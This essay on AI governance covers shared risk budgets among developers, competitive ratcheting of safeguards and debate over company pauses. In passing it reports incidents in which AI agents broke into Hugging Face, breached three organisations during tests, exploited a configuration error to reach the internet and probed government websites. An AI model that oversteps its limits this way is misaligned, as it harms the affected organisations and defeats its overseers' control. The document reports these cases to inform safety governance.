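Engineers already divide risk limits within a single system. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a maximum risk for each of an AI system's data, hardware and models, adds the three to get the total budget, and tracks how much of it each part is using. The same method works for several developers. If their shares of the risk add up to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed 1%, even if their failures are correlated, provided that each developer's estimate is right.

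Here are three ways to split a 1% yearly limit among five developers, with invented shares. A is the most capable and the first to cross the threshold, and E is the last.

| Developer | Equal shares | By capability | By order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| E | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

Equal shares are the easiest to explain and check. But when a sixth developer crosses, everyone's share drops to about 0.17%, so the existing companies have to lower their risk because a new one arrived. Equal shares also ignore size, even though a company running a million agents has more chances to fail than one running a thousand. And a company could try to claim two shares by splitting in two.

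Giving developers of more capable models larger shares of the total allowed risk would let the leaders keep operating, since the strongest models are presumably the hardest to make safe. But a developer could then earn a larger share by building a more dangerous model. Reversing the rule would remove that incentive but might leave the leaders with a limit they can't meet.

Dividing the budget by order of arrival keeps newcomers from raising the total, because earlier developers have already used it up. It also rewards whoever crosses first, which is a poor incentive in a race, and it would shut out D even if D were the most careful of the five companies. Under competitor clauses, by contrast, the first developer to cross must apply the full safeguards, and later ones may be allowed to do less.

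For separately added risks, the best starting point is probably to divide the allowance equally among developers, with some held back for newcomers. This requires the fewest contested judgements and doesn't reward being first or strongest. Replaceable risk is different, because the first company to publish a capable open-weight model uses up most of the allowance for that danger. Counting the same amount against each later developer would overstate what they added. Assigning replaceable risk by order of arrival is more accurate, and it puts the burden on the company that made the irreversible choice.

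### Objections to a shared limit

The most obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe their hacking figures as their own illustrative assumptions, and they found the evidence on biology too thin to support any number. The judgements in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* agreed with those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. With an error that large, five developers who each put their risk at 0.2% could really be at 2% each, making the total 9.6% instead of 1%.

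Developers won't discover the error quickly through experience. It would take about 1,500 years of operation without a disaster, or 300 years for five developers together, to be 95% confident from the record alone that a developer's yearly risk is below 0.2%. This assumes the risk stays constant, but the models change every few months. A developer with a share of 0.2% also has a strong incentive to estimate its risk at 0.19%.

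These are good reasons to distrust any claim of precise compliance, but they don't remove the need for a limit. Developers that refuse to state a number still accept some level of risk, and outsiders can't see what it is. Some conclusions also hold even if the estimates are far off. If five similar developers each use the whole allowance, the total risk is several times too high whether the allowance is 1% or 0.01%, unless their failures almost always coincide. A shared limit could start with escapes from testing, which are more common than disasters. Five companies could report how often their agents reach outside systems in the same unit, though these counts wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

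A harder objection to answer is that nobody is responsible for the total risk. Each developer judges its own models, on its own scale, with limited knowledge of the others. Anthropic comes closest to considering the total, because when it relies on marginal risk, it owes an extra analysis that covers competitors' capabilities and safeguards. But it decides for itself whether the industry's total risk is high enough to require that analysis, and it has a commercial interest in the result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes that other dangerous industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability for this, which are new or missing for AI. Who could enforce a limit on total risk is a question about rules that bind every developer.

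Developers can make it possible to add up their risks before then. Each could publish its absolute risk for each danger, measured against a world without AI, and estimate how much of that risk would remain if its own model were withdrawn. Marginal risks alone can't be added to find the total, because each developer has already subtracted the risk from the others' models. Five developers could each report a marginal risk close to zero while their total risk was far above any limit.

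## How one crossing weakens the next developer's safeguards

The combined risk from several developers can also grow over time, because each release changes what the next developer compares itself with. If every developer relaxes its safeguards a little in response and none tightens them again, safeguards get weaker with each release.

### Ten releases that all follow the rule

Suppose several developers have models that can help novices make weapons. The ratchet would work like this:

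1. One developer releases its model with weaker safeguards than it had promised.
2. Attackers start using the model, so the prevailing risk rises a little.
3. The next developer measures what its own model would add to this higher level. The addition looks small, so it relaxes its safeguards too.
4. Another developer makes the same comparison, starting from a level that now includes both models.

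Suppose every developer releases a model only if it raises the prevailing risk by no more than 10%. Let the risk before the first release be 100.

| Release | Prevailing risk afterwards | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though every developer obeys the rule. If the developers had instead fixed the limit at 10% above the original 100, the first release would have used the whole allowance and the rule would have blocked the second.

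In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario. They warned that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk indefinitely" could lead someone to release an unacceptably dangerous technology by accident. They propose that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before making any marginal comparison.

The 10% is invented, and the result depends on the steps staying that large. If each release added half as much as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total increase would never exceed about 21%. Better defences would also slow the growth. If society cut the risk by 5% after each release, for example by patching software faster, ten releases would multiply it by about 1.55, and a 9% cut would almost exactly cancel the growth. Kapoor and colleagues similarly ask analysts to anticipate how defences will adapt instead of treating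 them as fixed.

Biased estimates have the opposite effect. Williams and Freund note that a developer relying on an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. If each of the ten developers reported adding 10% but actually added 15%, the risk would quadruple.

The same thing can happen when developers claim only to match one another. Suppose two models count as equivalent if their success rates on a set of dangerous tasks are within 10 percentage points, and each new model scores 9 points higher than the last. After five releases, the success rate could rise from 40% to 85%, with every model "equivalent" to its predecessor but the last solving more than twice as many tasks as the first. Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the current one, after several rounds doctors may be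 prescribing a drug barely better than a placebo. One defence is to base the margin on the original drug's proven advantage over a placebo. For AI, this corresponds to comparing a model with a world without AI.

Open-weight models come closest to a real example. Scores on ExploitBench more than doubled in about two months, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3. Comparing each model only with the one before it would hide this increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects judging an open-weight release by what it adds to the previous one, and calls the practice "a slippery slope". The reason is that an open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently, whereas a hosted model can leave it when its developer withdraws the model.

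### The racing model

Safeguards can also weaken because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

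A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. Cutting therefore pays as long as

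s × e / μ > 1 / n

and the teams stop at s = μ / (e × n), or at total safety if that comes to more than 1.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, a team at total safety that cuts its safety by ε gains 0.5ε and loses 0.2ε. All five keep cutting until s reaches 0.4, where the gain has also fallen to 0.2ε and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, the first cut loses a team 0.5ε, as much as it gains, so neither team cuts.

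The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover teams that know their own capabilities and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
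| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all of these cases. More enmity between teams does too, except when there are two teams that know nothing about capabilities, because they take full precautions at either level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

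"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising result: risk can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity between teams. With e = 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers its safety level from 0.8 to 0.3. In the model, a rival catching up therefore weakens the leader's safeguards, even though the rival has released nothing and the leader's precautions work as well as before.

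Armstrong and colleagues describe a "persistent ratchet effect" in races that take some time, with each team cutting its precautions slightly until none gains by cutting further. But their model does not include those steps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a static game, in which the teams choose once and a disaster hurts all of them equally. The game also has a single winner, and only the winner's safety matters, whereas real developers release dangerous AI models side by side. It is therefore good evidence that competition can wear down precautions, but weak evidence of how far. It also predicts that precautions stop falling at some point, unlike the example of ten releases, which has no built-in end.

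Later models differ on whether fear of disaster slows the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms race however large the catastrophe is. A disaster hurts a firm equally whether it or its rival causes it, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the firm's choice between moving first and moving second.

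### The Challenger analogy

Standards can also slip without any competition. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known fault. The designers of its booster rockets had expected that hot gas would never damage the rubber seals in the joints, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. The shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the damage and judged it acceptable. When they found more damage after later flights, they judged it against what earlier flights had survived. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the "normalization of deviance" and stressed that the people involved believed they were following the rules.

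NASA's drift resembles that of a developer that takes each uneventful release as evidence that the next one will be safe, but the analogy has limits. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals, while an AI developer usually can't inspect a competitor's safeguards. NASA drifted without noticing, whereas companies have written the comparison with rivals into published policies, where outsiders can object to it. And a worn seal on one shuttle didn't make the next shuttle more dangerous, but each new open-weight model adds to what attackers can use.

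Vaughan also studied a case that ended in disaster. Organisations often relax overly strict rules and nothing bad happens, but few people write about those cases. After the escapes from testing in 2026, OpenAI added safeguards and paused some of its work instead of treating the failures as normal.

### How far "more protective than the other developer" holds

In its competitor clause, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far it can weaken them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of would-be attackers and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could go as low as 61%. If a less careful company then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 30%, OpenAI could go down to 31%. An equally capable open-weight model would lower the limit to almost zero.

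The promise therefore lets safeguards fall to the level of the least protected rival, which will often be a company that has promised nothing. OpenAI must also show that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but its clause sets no baseline for that comparison. If OpenAI measures each relaxation against conditions at the time, the step from 61% to 31% counts only as a change from 61%, and the earlier step from 90% is left out.

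If two developers both make this promise and measure protection the same way, they can't keep weakening each other's safeguards. If one blocks 90% and the other 85%, the first can drop to 86%, but the second then has no grounds to lower its own protection, because its rival is still better protected.

Without a common measure of safeguards, two companies can each weaken their own while believing they are still more protective than the other. Say one company has excellent filters and the other has excellent account monitoring. The first thinks filters matter most, so it considers its rival less protective and drops its own monitoring. The second thinks monitoring matters most and drops its filters by the same reasoning. Each is still ahead by its own standard, but both now protect the public less. OpenAI has asked for international standards that would include "agreed-upon baselines for the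 rigor of technical safeguards", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported in September 2026. Such a baseline would prevent this, provided that companies couldn't lower it for themselves.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 only Anthropic had a safety framework, and that framework mentioned rivals only for an extreme emergency. By April 2025 six large developers had frameworks that took other developers or existing tools into account in some way. Over the same period, companies tightened some of their safeguards.

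| Date | More conditional on others | Tighter, or matched upwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic may lower safeguards once a rival crosses, or is about to, without equivalent ones | |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind ties some protections to wide adoption; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools | |
| During 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause (April) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthen safeguards on new models |
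| February 2026 | Anthropic turns its strongest security promise into a recommendation for the industry | Anthropic promises to try to match rivals' better safeguards |
| April 2026 | | Google DeepMind adds protection against insiders for models that help with weapons |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI treats Astra as Critical and strengthens its safeguards; it also pledges to match Anthropic on outside evaluators |

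Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow them to weaken their standards collectively, and that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

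Much less of this trend can be traced to rivals than the dates suggest. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the clearest case of rivals' influence, because the company said that some of its promises made sense only if others matched them. Even so, it was responding to competitors' general conduct, and the explanation Williams and Freund report does not depend on any one model having crossed a threshold.

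OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own. It may have copied the idea, or both companies may have responded to the same conditions. More developers were approaching the thresholds, and companies were learning how burdensome their safeguards were. Government pressure was also weakening. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky later wrote that sufficient regulation wasn't looking likely.

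No developer is publicly known to have lowered a safeguard already in use because a rival crossed a threshold. Even Anthropic's rewrite weakened only promises about the future. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but nothing published by November 2026 shows one doing so. The record is therefore better evidence that developers weaken their promises in response to rivals than that they weaken safeguards in use. Weaker promises are still a concern because a developer that has made its promises conditional can later relax its safeguards without breaking them. Any relaxations that developers never announced would also be missing from the record.

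It is no easier to tell whether companies strengthen their safeguards because of one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened theirs in 2025 because of tests on their own models. Eleven companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did. They may have been imitating it, but 16 companies had also promised governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they would set thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capabilities a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his own proposals for legislation. The timing suggests that the companies watch each other closely, but the report describes proposals, not changes to safeguards.

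The pledge on evaluators is the best example of one company following another towards stronger safeguards. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match this. It is not yet clear how much access the evaluators will get at either company. Anthropic has itself promised to match rivals' safeguards, but only those that are more effective than its own and that it can adopt at a comparable cost, so the promise wouldn't cover a rival's expensive improvement.

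Companies don't seem to readily copy the best ideas in each other's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, but the median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores cover written commitments and involve some subjective judgement, so actual practice could be better or worse.

Stronger safeguards also don't guarantee a lower risk. In the earlier invented example, an unfiltered model adds 4 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and a filter that stops 90% of attackers reduces that to 0.4. If the next model would add 12 without a filter, a better filter that stops 95% would still leave 0.6, which is 50% more than before.

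### What could stop the ratchet

A fixed baseline is the only proposed measure that is enough by itself to stop the compounding, but it can block the wrong company. Suppose a reckless developer that never accepted the limit of 110 pushes the prevailing risk from 100 to 150. A careful developer whose hosted model would add 1% would then be unable to release anything, while the reckless one carried on. A fixed baseline is therefore better used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs the full safeguards than to ban every release above a certain total.

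Developers and governments also need to agree on when the baseline may move. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would allow its proposed limits to change as trust in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Either change could make a given capability safer, but a competitor's release would not. The twelve frameworks currently offer little to build on, since Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. They note that an explicit tolerance would make any later weakening visible.

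Cumulative accounting is more flexible. A developer records every release and every relaxed safeguard, estimates the effect of each, and limits the total. With a limit of 25%, the releases in the ten-release example would stop after the second, because a third would bring the total increase to 33%. This also prevents a company from splitting a 21% increase into two steps of 10%. The periodic review that Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models does not limit the total.

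How a developer handles uncertainty greatly affects such a record. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers may compare the threshold with the upper end of an estimate's range instead of the average. If each release probably adds 5% to the risk but could add 12%, ten releases multiply it by 1.6 on the central estimate and by 3.1 on the upper one. The paper also advises testing more closely when capability increases slightly. If a developer records increases below some margin as zero, its record will show no change while the risk grows.

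An expiry date would help most when a developer relaxes a safeguard because of a rival's hosted model. If a developer relaxed a filter in January because a competitor's was weak, and the competitor repaired it in March, the exception would lapse in July unless the developer could justify it again. Under OpenAI's present clause, it could continue. Expiry helps much less with open-weight models, since the developer could renew the exception with the same evidence. Renewals can also become routine. The United States Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act in 2001, made most of those parts permanent in 2006 and extended the others several times before they lapsed in 2020. A company would need someone outside the team that wants the exception to decide on its renewal.

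Having outsiders confirm the estimates addresses their bias. Few companies have even an internal check. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. But an honest outside evaluator would still approve all ten releases in the example, because each one adds only 10%. Evaluators can stop the ratchet only if their task includes measuring the total added since a fixed date.

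Researchers also disagree about what developers should publish. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities cut more corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports Fudenberg and Koh's opposite finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. The race in Armstrong's model happens only once, so teams cannot respond to what a rival did earlier, but real developers can. Publishing details of safeguards seems less risky than publishing exact capabilities, and a developer needs that information before it can claim to be more protective than a rival.

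Even willing companies struggle to produce reliable comparisons. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI calculates its own values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

Finally, developers could publish absolute risk next to marginal risk. In the example, marginal risk would stay at 10% while absolute risk climbed from 110 to 259, so readers could see the trend. Anthropic has promised something like this in the Risk Reports it plans to publish every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and internal ones that could pose significantly more risk, and give its reasons for going ahead.

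Publication doesn't force anyone to stop, though. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk while defending the release would cause much less of a stir than a broken promise to pause. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must get outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances. Readers can compare the absolute figure across reports only if the company keeps measuring it the same way.

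## Deciding whether to pause when rivals continue

If a developer can't make a model safe enough with the safeguards it has, it can stop training or hold the model back until it has better ones, or it can continue because its rivals will anyway. A developer that relaxes a filter or postpones a security programme can keep working, but one that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead.

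### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge

Until February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That implied it would stop if it couldn't provide them. The pledge was always conditional, as Williams and Freund point out, because Anthropic kept the right to lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, but many people read it as binding.

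Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping the pledge by telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He said that a company that stopped would probably lose its relevance, and that one that continued wouldn't add any risk.

Kaplan's last point holds for help with weapons that a rival's unguarded model already gives, but not for model escapes, because every developer adds its own risk of one.

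The worry about relevance is partly a worry about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he concedes that it works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

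Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, objects to binding promises in general. According to thezvi's summary, he thinks companies don't know enough to choose them well and end up regretting their choices. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different with strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power, but that without it "overreaching" can have serious downsides. He hasn't ruled out a company pausing alone, and says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour it.

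A pause could also serve as a warning. Williams and Freund argue that it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have moved others to act. But a company may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its weapons safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, and the laboratory trial with novices later found no clear effect. If Anthropic had halted all its training instead, it would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government a year later.

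Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, because without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They worried less than other critics because they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They still think Anthropic isn't doing enough by its own reasoning. If the real obstacle is that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

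### Which developer is the careful one

Those who argue for carrying on assume that somebody worse would otherwise take over. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom thezvi quotes, objected that once a company decides the race is better with it taking part, it can never decide to leave. thezvi expects developers to use other companies' conduct as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk.

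A small calculation shows how much depends on the rival being worse. Suppose that whichever company first builds a very powerful system determines how things turn out, as in the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let c be the chance of disaster if the developer goes on now, s the chance if it first pauses to improve its safeguards, and r the chance if a rival gets there first. If q is the probability that the rival overtakes it during the pause, pausing lowers the risk as long as

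q × r + (1 − q) × s < c

which for a rival at least as risky as the developer means that q must be below (c − s) / (r − s). With an invented c of 5%, the pause is worth it up to these values of q:

| Rival's risk (r) | Pause cuts own risk to 1% | Pause cuts own risk to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any value below 100% | Any value below 100% |
| 6% | 80% | 50% |
| 8% | 57% | 25% |
| 20% | 21% | 6% |

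If the rival is exactly as risky as the developer, pausing never raises the risk, however likely the rival is to overtake. The argument for continuing therefore holds only if the rival is clearly riskier or the pause would achieve little.

Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 8%, and each thinks the other would probably overtake it if it paused. Both continue, and both believe they have made the world safer. If the risk is really 5% for both, neither had a reason to continue except the revenue and influence it would have lost by pausing.

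Developers are badly placed to estimate r. OpenAI says it doesn't know what standards its competitors follow, and companies tend to trust their own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require one. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The organisations were breached whatever the cause, though Anthropic could reply that a misconfigured test is a different failure from a misaligned model.

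The calculation also changes if there is no single winner. Suppose both companies will run their systems side by side, and the rival will reach the same level first whatever the developer does. If the rival's system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 12.6% if the developer continues with a 5% risk of its own, and 8.9% if it pauses and resumes with a 1% risk. For dangers of this kind, the rival's greater recklessness is no reason to continue.

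Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because of a different rival, authoritarian states, which he thinks must not build powerful AI first. On that view r is very high, so even a modest chance of being overtaken would rule out a pause. But he also estimates that American companies are up to 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would keep q low for a pause of a few weeks. His argument is much stronger against a halt of a year or more.

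### Keeping a promise that looks unwise

Much of the argument over the rewrite confused whether Anthropic should stop, which depends on the consequences, with whether it may drop a promise to stop, which is about keeping its word. An observer whom thezvi quotes noticed that critics mostly spoke of duties and broken promises, while defenders spoke of the greater good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he calls unworkable and says it should never have published. But he also thinks a company that breaks a promise should answer for it. thezvi agrees, and adds that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. The critics wanted it to admit that it had broken a commitment, and wanted everyone to be more cautious about its next ones.

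Anthropic's critics had reason to feel misled. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now says he meant that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the company had used the promise to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to binding rules.

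Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded part of this. He said that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He disputed the point about regulation because he saw the early promises as a way to test rules that governments could later adopt.

Broken promises also have consequences, so the two arguments overlap. Companies can only slow down together if each believes the others will do what they say. thezvi thinks the rewrite made that trust harder to build, both between developers and with governments. Anthropic limited the damage by announcing the change before it had to choose because of a particular model, and thezvi thanks the company for that.

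Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used its escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think an honest admission is better than a promise that nobody will keep.

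Anthropic could also have dropped its promise to pause for dangers that rivals' models already pose and kept it for dangers that start in its own systems. Kaplan's reason for continuing doesn't apply to the second kind. Williams and Freund think the company could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would now pause if it failed to meet the few it has made.

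Amodei's November essay contains a new promise of sorts. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic would discover that safe AI was impossible and then act on it, and notes that Amodei doesn't explain how it would. The new promise is also much narrower than the old pledge, which covered a model that wasn't safe enough yet, a situation that can arise at every threshold. The new one applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible, and a company could go for decades without reaching that conclusion.

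### The pauses of 2026

While this argument went on, the two companies did pause some of their work, several times.

| Pause | What set it off | How long | Cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking | Two weeks for some late-stage training; its largest run restarted on 28 August | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | Anthropic said its guardrails prevented such behaviour |
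| Anthropic, August | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for its riskier training environments | Opus 5.5 still came out on 22 September | OpenAI had already paused |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got out to the internet | At most 11 days | "A real competitive cost" | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the incident |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of the company's safety standards | Missed its October release; GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November | A planned launch | Anthropic released two new models on 9 November |
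| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for the next generation, with no incident | At least six weeks, to January | "Very substantial", according to Amodei | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

The pause that OpenAI announced in August was a series of partial stops. Immediately after the break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In early August it told Axios that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that OpenAI says had no part in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Many of the Astra runs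 were still on hold on 18 August, with safety research due to restart first.

In this case the threshold worked as its designers intended, even though OpenAI's competitors carried on. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that this restraint would survive commercial pressure, and noted that Anthropic had walked back a similar pledge in February.

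Anthropic described its own halts at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, saying it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He wanted all the leading developers to adopt predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

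The September incident came after OpenAI had hardened its systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a research model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different events, in which agents probed government websites. Both outlets count it as the company's second pause in three months.

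OpenAI and Anthropic may hold back more models after GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside the two companies. Some staff thought that certain unreleased models might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping future models in-house and ending the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced either step. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, which is true of the risks that a model escapes or commits sabotage.

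Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five not triggered by an incident or by a finished model failing a standard. It applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the reason as better protection of the weights and better alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delay is partial, since smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time.

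Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and the company decides for itself when it is ready. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed in October before selling shares, so the announcement was old news. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

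Anthropic has added a small recurring pause. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

### What the pauses say about the case against pausing

The case for carrying on depends on how much one company's pause slows the field, how much safety work a lead makes possible, and whether rivals would pause too. The events of 2026 provide a little evidence on each.

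A developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over rivals. If it is three months ahead and its rivals keep their pace, a six-week pause delays the most advanced capabilities by six weeks and leaves it six weeks ahead. A six-month pause delays them by three months and leaves it three months behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a few months is about the longest that any one of them could delay the frontier. Rivals that learn from the leader's published work or train on its models' answers would also slow down a little.

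METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause delays about as much progress as a 12-week pause would have the year before. This increases how far a developer falls behind its rivals by pausing, and it equally increases the value of the delay to everyone who needs time to prepare.

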